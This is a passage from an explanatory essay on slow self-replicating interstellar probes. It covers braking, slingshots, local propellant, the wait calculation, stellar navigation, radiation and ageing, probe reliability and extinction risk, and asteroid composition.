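Using a rocket to brake a probe as well as accelerate it squares the required mass ratio. Turyshev's fastest nuclear electric spacecraft would need a ratio of 33 instead of 5.8 to stop from 155 km/s. If it split its original propellant load between accelerating and braking, it could cruise at about 78 km/s. A 10-light-year trip would then take about 39,000 years.

The Oberth effect can also help a probe brake. A probe approaching a Sun-like star at 95 km/s could enter orbit with a 15 km/s burn at 0.02 AU. A nuclear thermal rocket would need a mass ratio of about 5.5 for this, compared with 47,000 for shedding 95 km/s far from the star. Ion engines are far too weak, because the closest part of the pass lasts only about three hours, during which Turyshev's nuclear electric drive would change the probe's speed by a few metres per second. The probe would also have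 to store its hydrogen for more than 30,000 years and then fly through a narrow corridor close to the star.

A magnetic sail brakes without propellant. A large loop of superconducting wire produces a magnetic field, which deflects the thin electrically charged gas between the stars and so creates drag. If the gas contains 0.1 protons per cubic centimetre and the field deflects it across a radius of 500 km, a 500-tonne probe at 0.01c would slow to 300 km/s in about 360 years, over 0.9 light-years. A fusion engine could then remove the remaining speed with 3% of the probe's mass in propellant.

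A magnetic sail helps least at 30 km/s, because it slows the probe relative to the gas rather than the star. Gas near the Sun drifts past at about 25 km/s, so a probe that came to rest in it might still be moving past its target almost as fast as before. Nobody has flown a magnetic sail. Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out of their braking estimates for this kind of reason, though they note it would be far more efficient than a rocket.

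A light sail can brake by turning its face to the target star. Scientific American's *150-Year Journey to Alpha Centauri Proposed* describes a design by René Heller and Michael Hippke that uses the light of Alpha Centauri's stars to stop there. The sail would travel at almost 0.03c, which is not slow, and the design depends on an alignment of the three stars that happens once every 80 years.

A slower sail needs no special alignment. In principle, a sail that can leave the Sun at 105 km/s can stop from that speed at a similar star by reversing the manoeuvre. But most stars are red dwarfs, which are much dimmer. At a star as faint as Proxima Centauri, the same sail could stop from only about 21 km/s, even if it went close enough to get as hot as it did when leaving the Sun. The sail would also have to stay thin, flat and reflective during a flight of tens of thousands of years.

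### Slingshots around stars

Gravity assists work with stars as well as planets. As a probe swings round a moving star, its speed relative to the star is the same before and after, but its direction changes. It can therefore leave faster than it came, relative to the galaxy. The largest possible boost for a probe that skims the surface of a Sun-like star is almost 60 km/s if it approaches at 30 km/s. If it approaches at 0.01c, the star has less time to bend its path and the boost is at most about 125 km/s, a gain of 4%.

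Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated what this would do for a growing fleet. Their probes start at 0.00003c, about 9 km/s, which is well below the slow range. They follow one of three strategies:

- **Powered flight:** each probe flies to the nearest unvisited star under its own power, stopping each time.
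- **Nearest-star slingshot:** each probe takes the same route but never slows down, and gains speed at each star.
- **Maximum boost:** each probe chooses the star that will give it the largest gain in speed, even if that star is further away.

Nicholson and Forgan simulated each strategy ten times in each of four regions, the largest containing 200,000 stars. In that region, a single probe that could not copy itself needed about 10 billion years with powered flight or maximum boost, and 100 million years with nearest-star slingshots. Self-replicating probes needed 5 to 10 million years with powered flight or maximum boost, and about 1 million years with nearest-star slingshots. Some of these probes reached about 0.01c. Extrapolating to the whole galaxy, Nicholson and Forgan estimate about 100 million years for powered flight and 10 million years for slingshots.

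Replication therefore mattered more than the slingshots did. The absolute times are less reliable, because the simulated stars are about ten times as crowded as those near the Sun and stay in fixed positions. Every probe also receives instant updates on where all the others are going. This made the final stage inefficient, because distant probes claimed the last few stars before nearer ones could.

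The larger difficulty for settlement is that the slingshot probes never stop. Nicholson and Forgan assume that each probe gathers enough gas and dust in flight to build a copy. Even if space contained one atom per cubic centimetre, a one-square-kilometre scoop would collect only about 160 kg over 10 light-years, almost all of it hydrogen and helium. Perhaps 3 kg would be the heavier elements that make up most machines. A heavy factory needs an asteroid, and a probe must shed all the speed it gained to visit one, so the powered strategy, with its longer times, is the relevant one for settlers.

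### Propellant from local materials

Once it has stopped, the probe has to supply its daughters. What they need depends on their engines.

| Engine | What it uses | Where to find it | What the factory has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or nuclear thermal | Hydrogen, and oxygen for chemical rockets | Comets, icy moons, water-bearing asteroids | Heat the ice or rock, split the water with electricity, and liquefy the gases |
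| Ion | Xenon today; possibly magnesium or other metals | Metals in most rocky asteroids | Separate the metal from oxygen and purify it |
| Fusion | Deuterium, helium-3 | Deuterium in ice, helium-3 in gas giants | Separate rare isotopes from very large amounts of ice or gas |
| Light sail | No propellant | Metal or carbon in asteroids | Make very thin, reflective film |

Water is the easiest propellant to obtain, but rockets that use it are suited to moving around a star system or making a short burn close to a star. Most ion engines run on xenon, a trace gas even in the Earth's atmosphere and almost absent from asteroids. Turyshev's 20-tonne spacecraft would need 14 to 17 tonnes of xenon, so daughter probes would almost certainly have to use something else.

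Magnesium is a plausible substitute for xenon because it is a major ingredient of asteroid rock. Its atoms are also lighter, so reaching an exhaust velocity of 88 km/s would take only about 900 volts, compared with about 5,000 for xenon. But magnesium vapour solidifies on cold surfaces, including the spacecraft's own, and the engine would need a new design. A probe that carried only xenon engines and plans for them could be stranded even with plenty of magnesium nearby.

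Fuel for the reactor is scarcer than propellant. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that Mercury contains about 3 trillion tonnes of uranium, even if uranium makes up only one part in 100 million of the planet. But only 0.7% of uranium in today's Solar System is uranium-235, the readily fissionable kind. A small space reactor uses about 30 kg of it. To get that much from rock with the same concentration of uranium, the factory would have to process about 400 million tonnes, equal to an asteroid nearly 700 metres across. Uranium-235 also decays faster than the common kind, so it would be rarer still in older star systems. A factory with a working reactor could turn common uranium into plutonium and mine far less rock, but it would need a nuclear fuel plant.

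A fusion probe travelling at 0.01c needs an even more unusual material, deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Water like the Earth's contains about 35 grams of it per tonne. A probe that weighs 500 tonnes empty, runs on deuterium alone and has a mass ratio of 1.8 needs about 400 tonnes of fuel. To extract that much from ice with the same deuterium content as the Earth's water, the factory would have to process a block more than 200 metres on a side. Some comets are up to three times as rich in deuterium, and leaving them takes almost no energy.

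Gas giants contain helium-3, and Jupiter's atmosphere has about 30 grams of it per tonne. Nicholson and Forgan note that Freitas considered both capturing comets and mining atmospheres for his probe. At Jupiter, however, a loaded tanker must reach about 42 km/s just to orbit above the clouds, which is faster than the slowest probes cruise. Smaller giants like Uranus, where the tanker needs about 15 km/s, are easier. Armstrong and Sandberg use tritium in their fusion example, but it is unsuitable for braking a slow probe because half of it decays every 12 years. Almost none would remain after a 1,000-year flight unless the probe made more on the way.

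Gathering fuel may take longer than building the machines. Freitas's probe needs 500 years to copy itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg attribute most of that time to slowly gathering fusion fuel. At 0.01c, where build time is a large share of each cycle, this delay would slow the settlement front.

A factory can also save propellant by using a launch engine that stays in the home system. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest coilguns, which accelerate a probe along a line of magnets, or lasers that push it from behind. A coilgun that accelerates a probe at 1,000 times the Earth's gravity must be 45 km long to launch it at 30 km/s. To reach 0.01c, it would have to be 450,000 km long, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

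### Whether to wait for a faster probe

"We'll be the first to leave, and the last to arrive," Johnston told GeekWire about Fermi Explorer. If a probe leaves today at 30 km/s for a star 10 light-years away, and a second probe follows a thousand years later at 300 km/s, the second overtakes the first 111 years after its own launch, when both are 0.11 light-years from home. The second probe arrives 11,000 years from now, 89,000 years before the first.

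In 2006, Andrew Kennedy worked out when it makes sense to stop waiting, using a voyage to Barnard's Star as an example. He called this the wait calculation. If the speed of new probes grows by a steady percentage each year, the arrival date first gets earlier as departure is put off and then gets later. The earliest arrival comes from leaving when

travel time = 1 ÷ annual growth rate of speed

At that point, waiting another year shortens the journey by one year. The table applies this rule to a star 10 light-years away, assuming a speed of 30 km/s today.

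| Yearly growth in speed | Best time to leave | Speed at departure | Travel time | Arrival from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 690 years | 0.1c | 100 years | 790 years |
| 0.1% | After 4,600 years | 0.01c | 1,000 years | 5,600 years |
| 0.01% | After 23,000 years | 300 km/s | 10,000 years | 33,000 years |
| 0.001% | Now | 30 km/s | 100,000 years | 100,000 years |

If the aim is to arrive as early as possible, launching today at 30 km/s makes sense only if engines will barely improve for tens of thousands of years. Launching at 0.01c is easier to justify, because progress only has to be slower than about 0.1% a year by the time probes can fly that fast. Physical limits will eventually end steady growth in engine speed, but they lie well above the slow range, and at 30 km/s almost any further progress would let a later probe arrive first.

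### The case for going fast

Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes directly to distant galaxies at 0.5c to 0.99c, instead of the usual short hops between neighbouring stars. Robots would first dismantle Mercury and build solar collectors from it. Energy from the collectors would speed up the work, so dismantling the whole planet would take about 31 years. The collectors would then power the probe launchers. The case that needs the most launch energy uses fusion-braked probes at 0.8c, and about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch them to every galaxy within reach at that speed. Within a galaxy, two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach nearly every star.

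These figures depend on a replicator that weighs only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this mass by comparing the replicator to acorns and bacteria, which build large structures or copies of themselves from tiny beginnings. A 500-tonne replicator would increase the six hours to 11,400 years.

Payload mass matters most for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a very efficient fission rocket, with an exhaust velocity of about 0.04c. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 0.5c, the probe needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes, roughly a million times the replicator's mass. Stopping a 500-tonne factory with the same engine would require a launch mass of about 520 million tonnes from 0.5c, but only about 640 tonnes from 0.01c. The best reason for going slowly may therefore be that it allows a heavy, ordinary factory, built from machines that engineers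 understand.

Direct flights would also be difficult for slow probes, because they couldn't collect fresh material for repairs on the way. At 0.01c, a probe sent straight to the far side of the galaxy would have to last several million years. Short hops would take somewhat longer overall, but a probe would have to last only about 1,000 years between stops.

Another reason for speed is that investors would get their returns sooner. A colony could send home scientific results, designs and other information that took vast amounts of energy or computation to produce. The possible return is enormous, because a Sun-like star puts out about 5 million billion times as much energy in a year as it takes to accelerate a 500-tonne probe to 0.01c. But investors would have to wait for it, while money put to other uses would earn interest.

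If the return is a whole year of the star's output, and each unit of energy is worth as much there as at home, a 0.01c mission over 10 light-years breaks even at an interest rate of about 3.6% a year. With the same launch cost, the break-even rate falls to 0.36% at 300 km/s and 0.036% at 30 km/s. Slower launches need less energy, but this hardly changes the result. The calculation is also generous, since the energy would stay at the star and only information would come back. Investors would also have to trust the colony to recognise their claim after 1,000 years or more. If it did not, everyone at home might benefit from its discoveries, but nobody would have much reason to pay for the mission.

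### What a slow start costs

Arriving late does the most harm when others are also expanding. Suppose one front advances at 0.005c and a rival front sets out 10,000 years later at 0.05c. The rival catches up when the first front is about 56 light-years from home. By then the first group holds fewer than 2,000 stars, and the rival can take nearly all the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this kind of reasoning could lead even civilisations with no wish to expand to launch early, to keep others from getting there first.

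If there are no rivals, a slow start does very little harm. The stars will not move out of reach, and a Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion years, so arriving 100,000 years late wastes only 0.001% of its lifetime. The makers of a slow probe can also launch a faster one later, and would lose only the first probe and the work of building it.

The wait calculation assumes that somebody will still be able and willing to launch in 690 or 4,600 years. Launching a slow probe early is insurance against that assumption being wrong, because if progress stops or the civilisation collapses before then, a probe that left at 30 km/s will be the only one on its way.

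## Staying on course and in working order for thousands of years

A slow probe coasts between stars with its engine off, so a small error in direction takes it further off course the longer it flies. On a 10-light-year trip, it also has to last 1,000 to 100,000 years with no sunlight for power and nobody to repair it. Keeping the probe working is much harder than steering it.

### Aiming at a moving star

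A star moving at 30 km/s relative to the Sun travels a whole light-year in 10,000 years, so the launchers have to aim at the place where it will be when the probe arrives. If they get a velocity slightly wrong, the error grows steadily:

miss distance = sideways velocity error × flight time

A sideways velocity error of 0.1 km/s over 10,000 years makes the probe miss by about 210 AU, seven times Neptune's distance from the Sun. An error along the line of flight changes only when the probe arrives.

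| Sideways velocity error | Miss at 0.01c | Miss at 300 km/s | Miss at 30 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 km/s, from the launch | 21 AU | 210 AU | 2,100 AU |
| 12.5 m/s, from an overlooked planet like Jupiter | 2.6 AU | 26 AU | 260 AU |
| 0.44 m/s, from measuring the star's motion | 0.09 AU | 0.9 AU | 9 AU |

The smallest error in the table comes from Gaia, a European space telescope that mapped the positions and motions of more than a billion stars. *Membership Determination of 45 Open Clusters Beyond 3 kpc* (2026) gives typical errors of 0.02 to 0.03 milliarcseconds a year for the sideways motion of bright stars in Gaia's third data release. (There are 3.6 million milliarcseconds in a degree.) For a star 10 light-years away, 0.03 milliarcseconds a year is a speed error of 0.44 m/s. Gaia's error in the star's distance is about 58 AU, which would shift the arrival of a 300 km/s probe by 11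 months.

Gaia's fourth data release, published on 2 December 2026, draws on five and a half years of observations, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026). Astronomers expected the longer record to cut the errors in stars' sideways motion by a little under half, and Sahlmann (2025), Gaia's project scientist, reported that the new data met or beat expectations. That would reduce the miss at 300 km/s from 0.9 AU to about 0.5 AU. However, according to ESA's *Expected Science Performance for the nominal and the extended mission*, its error figures cover only random scatter, and systematic errors are much harder to assess.

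An unseen companion could cause a larger error. Jupiter's gravity moves the Sun at about 12.5 m/s in a 12-year cycle. If astronomers watched another star for only part of such a cycle and mistook a similar motion for a steady drift, they would aim a 300 km/s probe about 26 AU off target. Longer observation solves this for planets like Jupiter, but a companion that takes centuries to complete an orbit is harder to recognise.

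Gravity also bends the probe's path. The galaxy pulls the probe and the target star almost equally, and the difference moves them apart by about 0.1 AU over 10,000 years, or roughly 10 AU over 100,000 years. A Sun-like star that passes one light-year from a 30 km/s probe changes the probe's velocity by about 1 m/s, which shifts its position by another 10 AU if half of a 100,000-year journey remains. Navigators can predict most of these shifts from a good map of the stars.

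The push from the probe's own heat is harder to predict. Pioneer 10 and 11 slowed very slightly as they left the Solar System because they radiated more heat forwards than backwards. A sideways push of the same strength would move a probe almost 300 AU off course over 10,000 years. Spinning the probe averages out most of this push, and a probe that has gone cold is barely affected.

### Why early corrections are cheap

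To hit the target after a launch error, the probe has to make up the whole predicted miss in the time it has left:

correction = launch velocity error × total flight time ÷ time left

The table applies this to the 0.1 km/s error on a 10,000-year flight at 300 km/s. The last column assumes an ion engine with an exhaust velocity of 30 km/s.

| Time left | Change of velocity | Propellant, as a share of the probe's remaining mass |
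|---|---|---|
| 9,900 years | 0.101 km/s | 0.3% |
| 5,000 years | 0.2 km/s | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | 1 km/s | 3.4% |
| 100 years | 10 km/s | 40% |
| 10 years | 100 km/s | 2,700% |

With 100 years left, a course correction must be a hundred times as large as it would have been at launch. Waiting a century or even a millennium after launch makes little difference, so the probe has plenty of time to measure how far off course it is.

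The launchers would notice such a large error long before that. Two widely separated ground stations can now find a spacecraft's direction to about 2 milliarcseconds by comparing its signal with that of a distant quasar (Bailer-Jones 2021, *Lost in space?*). After a year at 300 km/s, the probe would be 63 AU away and about 3 million km off course, while the tracking error would be only about 100 km. A factory at another star could track its daughter probes in the same way, but only if it also built the antennas.

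Small errors that show up later still need correcting. Correcting a predicted miss of 1 AU takes a velocity change of about 5 m/s with 900 years left and about 47 m/s with a century left. If a probe stays dormant for most of the journey and checks its course only near the end, any correction it needs will be much larger.

### How a probe finds its position

Tracking a probe from home becomes less effective as its signal weakens and replies take years. The probe can instead find its own position from parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby star against more distant ones when the observer moves. If the probe measures the direction of a star whose position it knows, it must lie on a line through that star. A second star in a different direction gives a second line, and the probe is where the two lines meet.

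Measurement errors keep the lines from meeting exactly. An error of one arcsecond shifts a line sideways by one AU for each parsec (3.26 light-years) between the probe and the star, so nearby stars make the best landmarks.

*A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons* (Lauer, Munro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this method with the NASA spacecraft that flew past Pluto. In April 2020, New Horizons was 47 AU from the Sun and leaving the Solar System at about 14 km/s, roughly half the lowest speed in the slow range. Its camera, with a mirror about 21 cm across, took six usable pictures each of Proxima Centauri and Wolf 359. Proxima appeared 32 arcseconds away from its position as seen by telescopes on Earth at the same time, and Wolf 359 about 16 arcseconds away.

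From the spacecraft's pictures and the Gaia catalogue, Lauer and colleagues calculated a position with an expected error of 0.44 AU. The calculated position was 0.35 AU from the true one, known from radio tracking. This was the first time anyone had located a spacecraft in three dimensions from the directions of nearby stars. Gaia's distances to the two stars are uncertain by about 20 and 80 AU, but this barely affects the result because moving a star along the line between it and the spacecraft doesn't shift that line sideways.

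Calculations show that a probe can nearly always improve its position estimate more by taking extra pictures of the two best stars than by adding other stars. Near the Sun, the best two are Proxima Centauri and Barnard's Star, and no third star is close enough to be worth the effort. A probe travelling between two other stars would use different ones.

Bailer-Jones worked out a more general method, which gives velocity as well as position, and tested it in simulations. The probe measures the angles between pairs of stars. These angles depend on the probe's position because of parallax, and on its velocity because of aberration, a shift in the stars' apparent directions caused by the observer's motion. At 30 km/s the shift can reach about 20 arcseconds. An onboard computer guesses the probe's position and velocity, calculates the angles that would result, and adjusts the guess until the calculated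 angles match the measured ones.

| Stars used | Accuracy of each angle | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 arcsecond | 3 AU | 2 km/s |
| 100 | 1 arcsecond | 1.3 AU | 0.7 km/s |
| 20 | 0.1 arcseconds | 0.3 AU | 0.2 km/s |
| 20 | 0.001 arcseconds | 0.003 AU | 2 m/s |

Commercial star trackers already measure angles to about one arcsecond, and the Hipparcos satellite reached 0.001 arcseconds in the 1990s. In simulations with probes up to 10 light-years from the Sun, the method worked as well below 500 km/s as at a large fraction of the speed of light, so it covers the whole speed range of slow probes. It needs more stars than the New Horizons method because it solves for seven unknowns: three for position, three for velocity and one for time.

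Bailer-Jones designed the method for flights of decades, but a slow probe would travel for so long that its star catalogue would become inaccurate. If the error grows by 0.02 milliarcseconds a year, catalogued positions would be off by only 2 milliarcseconds after a century but by 2 arcseconds after 100,000 years. That would cause an error of about 6 AU in the probe's calculated position. The probe would have to remeasure the stars as it travelled and update the catalogue itself.

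On the final approach, the probe hardly needs a star catalogue. If the target star stays fixed against the distant background, the probe is heading straight for it. Suppose a 300 km/s probe is one light-year away and on course to miss by 1 AU. Over the next century, the target would drift by 0.36 arcseconds, about twice the measurement error of New Horizons with six pictures. A small camera would therefore detect the drift while correcting the course still required a velocity change of only about 5 m/s.

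Pulsars, spinning neutron stars that send out very regular pulses, could give much finer positions. If a pulse arrives earlier than expected, the probe is closer to the pulsar than calculated. Bailer-Jones cites simulations that used pulsars to locate a spacecraft to within 2 km at distances of up to 30 AU, though gas between the stars may spoil the accuracy light-years from home. Lauer and colleagues report that X-ray pulsar navigation has worked in tests on spacecraft in Earth orbit.

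A probe that has been dormant for centuries would first have to work out which of a pulsar's pulses it was receiving, since they all look alike. Pulses one second apart are 300,000 km apart in space, and even the best star measurements in the table leave a position error of about 450,000 km, which is too large to identify the pulse. Comparing signals from several pulsars can identify it. But a probe that only has to reach an asteroid belt several AU wide can navigate using star measurements alone.

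### Dust and cosmic rays

The damage from dust depends on speed. A one-milligram grain, about a millimetre across, hits with 450 joules at 30 km/s, about as much energy as a pistol bullet. At 300 km/s it hits with 45,000 joules, and at 0.01c with 4.5 million, slightly more than a kilogram of TNT releases.

Such grains are rare. If space contains one atom of gas per cubic centimetre and dust makes up 1% of the mass, each square metre of the probe's front meets about 1.6 milligrams of dust over 10 light-years. Most of this dust should be grains less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The probe meets the same mass of dust at any speed, but the impacts deliver about 700 joules per square metre at 30 km/s and 7 million at 0.01c. A long, narrow probe could probably withstand the fine dust if a thin sheet some distance ahead broke up grains before they reached the hull. The main danger at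 0.01c is hitting a single large grain, and the number of such grains is poorly known.

Cosmic rays damage a slow probe more than a fast one. They are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, travelling at close to the speed of light, and they arrive at about the same rate whether the probe moves at 30 km/s or 0.01c, so the damage depends on how long the flight lasts. They flip bits in computer memory, knock atoms out of place in crystals and leave trapped charge in chips.

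Lightly shielded equipment between the stars might absorb roughly 0.5 gray a year, where one gray is one joule per kilogram. Over a 10-light-year trip, that adds up to 500 gray at 0.01c (1,000 years), 5,000 at 300 km/s (10,000 years) and 50,000 at 30 km/s (100,000 years). Chips built for space typically tolerate between 1,000 and 10,000 gray, so today's toughest might survive the radiation on the 10,000-year flight but would need heavy shielding on the 100,000-year one.

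One reader of Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, suggests embedding the probes in ice. Two metres of ice around a vault two metres across would weigh about 100 tonnes and might cut the radiation dose several-fold. Matching the protection of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 11 metres of ice, or 7,000 tonnes. The probe has to accelerate and stop the ice too, so with an exhaust speed and a cruise speed of 30 km/s, 100 tonnes of ice adds 740 tonnes to the launch mass. It makes sense to shield only the chips and the stored designs, and to use the ice as water or propellant after arrival.

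### Ageing materials and fading data

Even without radiation, a machine changes as it sits in space. Marinko, who has worked in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, lists several ways in which this happens:

- Atoms diffuse across solder joints and between the thin layers in electronics.
- Metal parts under constant load slowly stretch, a process called creep.
- Tin and zinc coatings grow fine metal whiskers, which can cause short circuits.
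- Materials lose gas to the vacuum, and clean metal surfaces that touch can weld together.

Marinko argues that joints and thin films are not truly stable. They last for a normal working life because their atoms move too slowly to matter in that time, but over 10,000 years the movement could matter.

Cold greatly slows many of these processes. The rate of diffusion is roughly proportional to e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy an atom needs to move, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a plausible value for some processes in electronics, cooling a part from 27°C to −73°C slows diffusion by a factor of about 760,000. Diffusion over 100,000 years at −73°C would then age the part about as much as seven weeks at 27°C.

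Keeping a robot cold works well against diffusion and creep, but not against everything on Marinko's list. Radiation still knocks atoms out of place in a cold crystal, and they are less able to move back. Pure tin can crumble into a different form below 13°C. Parts made of several materials strain at the joints because the materials shrink by different amounts as they cool. Engineers can test for some of this by heating parts to speed up their ageing, but a test lasting a few years can't rule out a slow process that nobody has thought of.

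Stored designs decay too. Flash memory, for example, holds each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away over years or decades. Marks etched into metal or glass should last longer, and extra copies can protect the designs in any medium.

Suppose the designs fill 10^15 bits (125 terabytes), and one bit in a million goes wrong between checks. A single copy would have a billion wrong bits after the first check. If the probe kept three copies and took a majority vote on each bit, about 3,000 errors would get through. With five copies, about one error in total would get through over 100 rounds of checking and restoring the data. Data decay is therefore manageable as long as the probe can wake up, read all the copies and write new ones.

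### Power far from any star

A dormant probe would need power to restart its systems. Halfway through a 10-light-year flight, a square kilometre of solar panels would receive about 0.014 watts from the Sun. The Voyager probes use heat from decaying plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, so only one part in 2,600 remains after 1,000 years. To supply one watt of electricity at the end of a 1,000-year flight at 0.01c, converting 6% of the heat, the probe would have to carry almost 80 kg of plutonium-238 at launch. On a 10,000-year flight at 300 km/s, every atom of that supply would decay before arrival.

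A nuclear reactor suits long flights better because its fuel barely decays while the reactor is off. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. Splitting 1% of the 30 kg of uranium-235 in a small space reactor would release enough heat to average 78 watts over 10,000 years. The probe could run the reactor for a few weeks each century to check its course, refresh its data and test its equipment, then shut it down and go cold again.

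The reactor's fuel would last, but its machinery might not. After a century of standing still, the control rods have to move, the pumps and generators have to start, and a timer has to switch the reactor on. A battery would be dead after the first few decades, so the timer also needs a long-lived source of power. No engineer has ever had to restart a reactor after a century idle, and this one would need a hundred such restarts in a row.

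### How far the Voyagers' record reaches

The two Voyager spacecraft left Earth in 1977 and have worked for almost half a century. According to Marinko, they have survived by using backup systems and switching off instruments, and there is essentially no evidence about how well machines last beyond about 50 years. Fifty years is 5% of the flight time at 0.01c, 0.5% at 300 km/s and 0.05% at 30 km/s.

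The Voyagers' survival so far is little evidence that they could last even another century. If spacecraft like them failed at random after an average of 70 years, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of both lasting 49 years. Looking only at the Voyagers also leaves out probes that failed sooner. Pioneer 10 and 11, which left a few years earlier, fell silent after about 31 and 22 years as their power ran down. And engineers on Earth have repeatedly sent the Voyagers new instructions to work around faults, which a probe light-years away would have to do by itself.

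Models of galactic exploration often assume that probes last far longer than the Voyagers have so far. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites a simulation of probes that can't copy themselves but last between 1 million and 100 million years. The lower figure is about 20,000 times the Voyagers' record.

The Voyagers' record doesn't show that long flights are impossible, since nobody designed them to last thousands of years. They have been switched on and warm throughout, while a slow probe could spend more than 99% of its flight cold and switched off. But a machine can still fail while switched off, and nobody has tested one in that state for even a century.

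### Spares and self-repair

Spare parts help a great deal against random failures, but a complex machine needs many of them. Suppose each copy of a part has a 10% chance of surviving the flight. With 22 copies, there is a 90% chance that at least one still works. But if the probe needs 100 different kinds of part and carries 22 copies of each, the chance of having a working copy of every kind is only about one in 38,000. The probe would need 66 copies of each to raise that chance to 91%.

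Spares help much less against steady ageing. If a seal crumbles after 8,000 years, all 66 copies crumble at about the same time, so the probe has to make a new seal or carry one of a different design.

A self-replicating probe has an unusual advantage here because it already carries a seed factory. If it can make a part from asteroid rock, it may also be able to make it from a worn part or stored metal. It could power up every few centuries, melt down its oldest parts and replace them. Its survival would then depend partly on its closure, the share of its own parts it can make. The parts it can't make, probably including its chips, would limit how long it lasts.

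Marinko objects that "the repair systems age too". The workshop has to renew its own tools before they wear out, without fresh material, and this takes far more power than a dormant probe uses. Nobody has built such a workshop, even on Earth. The alternative is to accept that many probes will fail on the way.

### Sending more probes instead of better ones

The offspring number brings these risks together:

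offspring number = daughters launched × chance of arriving × chance of replicating

If the number stays below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the line dies out.

Faster probes are much more likely to arrive. The next table assumes that probes fail at random after an average of 10,000 years, and that half of those that arrive replicate.

| Speed | Flight time for 10 light-years | Chance of arriving | Daughters needed for an offspring number of 2 |
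|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 1,000 years | 90% | 5 |
| 300 km/s | 10,000 years | 37% | 11 |
| 30 km/s | 100,000 years | 0.0045% | 88,000 |

Launching extra probes can make up for the losses on a flight about as long as a probe's average lifetime, but not on one ten times as long. A speed of 30 km/s is practical only if the average lifetime is closer to 100,000 years, in which case 11 daughter probes would be enough.

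An offspring number above 1 doesn't guarantee success, because the first factory may be unlucky. If the number of successful daughters follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when there are many launches and each has a small chance of success, a factory with an offspring number of R has no successful daughters with probability e^(−R). When R is 2, this is 13.5%. The line can also die later, if every successful daughter's own line dies out. The total risk, q, therefore satisfies

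q = e^(−R × (1 − q))

If R is 2, q is about 20%. Starting with two factories lowers the risk to 4%, and three lower it to less than 1%, because all their lines would have to fail.

| Offspring number | Extinction risk from one factory | Factories needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | No number is enough |
| 1.1 | 82% | 24 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 3 |
| 3 | 6% | 2 |

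The senders also have to establish the first factories. If one probe in five arrives and becomes a working factory, and the offspring number is 2 from then on, 27 probes from home give a 99% chance of founding a line that lasts. If only one in ten succeeds, the senders need 56 probes, and each later factory has to launch 20 daughters instead of 10 to keep the offspring number at 2. Halving the reliability roughly doubles the number of launches, but launching twice as many probes may be easier than making a machine twice as reliable over 10,000 years.

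Peacock is more pessimistic in *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), arguing that self-replicating probes, like species, face one survival test after another, and that the share that survives falls as a power of the number of tests. This pattern, Lotka's law, comes from a 1926 study of how many papers scientists publish. If the power is 2, only a hundredth as many lines survive ten tests as survive one. Spreading widely might then be almost as hard for probes as for living species, even though probes can multiply.

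The power law poorly describes probes that fail independently. With an offspring number of 2, most of the 20% extinction risk falls in the first generation, and only about one percentage point remains after the third. By then a surviving line usually has several factories, so losing one is much less of a threat to the line. Peacock offers the power law as a working hypothesis and agrees that applying it to probes needs more study.

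The argument is stronger for dangers that all the probes share. If every probe carries the same seal and the seal lasts 8,000 years, all 27 founding probes will fail during a 10,000-year flight. Sending probes of several designs would protect against this, but each design would need its own tests and factory.

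## Mining and refining an asteroid without people

Once a probe has stopped at a star, it has to turn rock into metal, glass, silicon, carbon and water pure enough to make parts from. Its cruise speed hardly matters at this stage, because the rock is the same whether the probe arrived at 30 km/s or at 0.01c. The difficulty is mining and smelting on a small body with no air and almost no gravity. Spacecraft have returned about 127 grams of asteroid material to Earth so far, and nobody has made metal from asteroid rock in space.

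### What asteroids contain

Astronomers classify asteroids mainly by the light they reflect. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, a design study for robot builders, describes three main groups:

- **C-type (carbonaceous), more than 75% of asteroids:** weak, crumbly rock with the most water and carbon.
- **S-type (stony), less than 17%:** silicate rock with more free metal.
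- **M-type (metallic), about 8%:** rich in metal and the hardest to crush.

The best evidence comes from samples of two carbonaceous asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams from Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams from Bennu in 2023. Both closely resemble the CI chondrites, a rare group of meteorites. According to *Low-Temperature Aqueous Alteration of Chondrites*, the Bennu material is about 80% clay-like minerals by volume, 10% iron sulphides and 5% oxides.

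*The Elemental Abundances of Ryugu* (Yokoyama, Dauphas and colleagues, 2024) combines six earlier sets of measurements into one list. The last column below is calculated as if a factory recovered every atom.

| Element | Amount in a tonne of Ryugu rock | Rock needed for a tonne of the element |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 395 kg | 2.5 tonnes |
| Iron | 200 kg | 5 tonnes |
| Silicon | 126 kg | 8 tonnes |
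| Magnesium | 111 kg | 9 tonnes |
| Carbon | 45 kg | 22 tonnes |
| Nickel | 12 kg | 84 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 10 kg | 97 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 9 kg | 110 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 0.8 kg | 1,300 tonnes |
| Copper | 0.126 kg | 7,900 tonnes |
| Silver | 0.0002 kg | 5.1 million tonnes |

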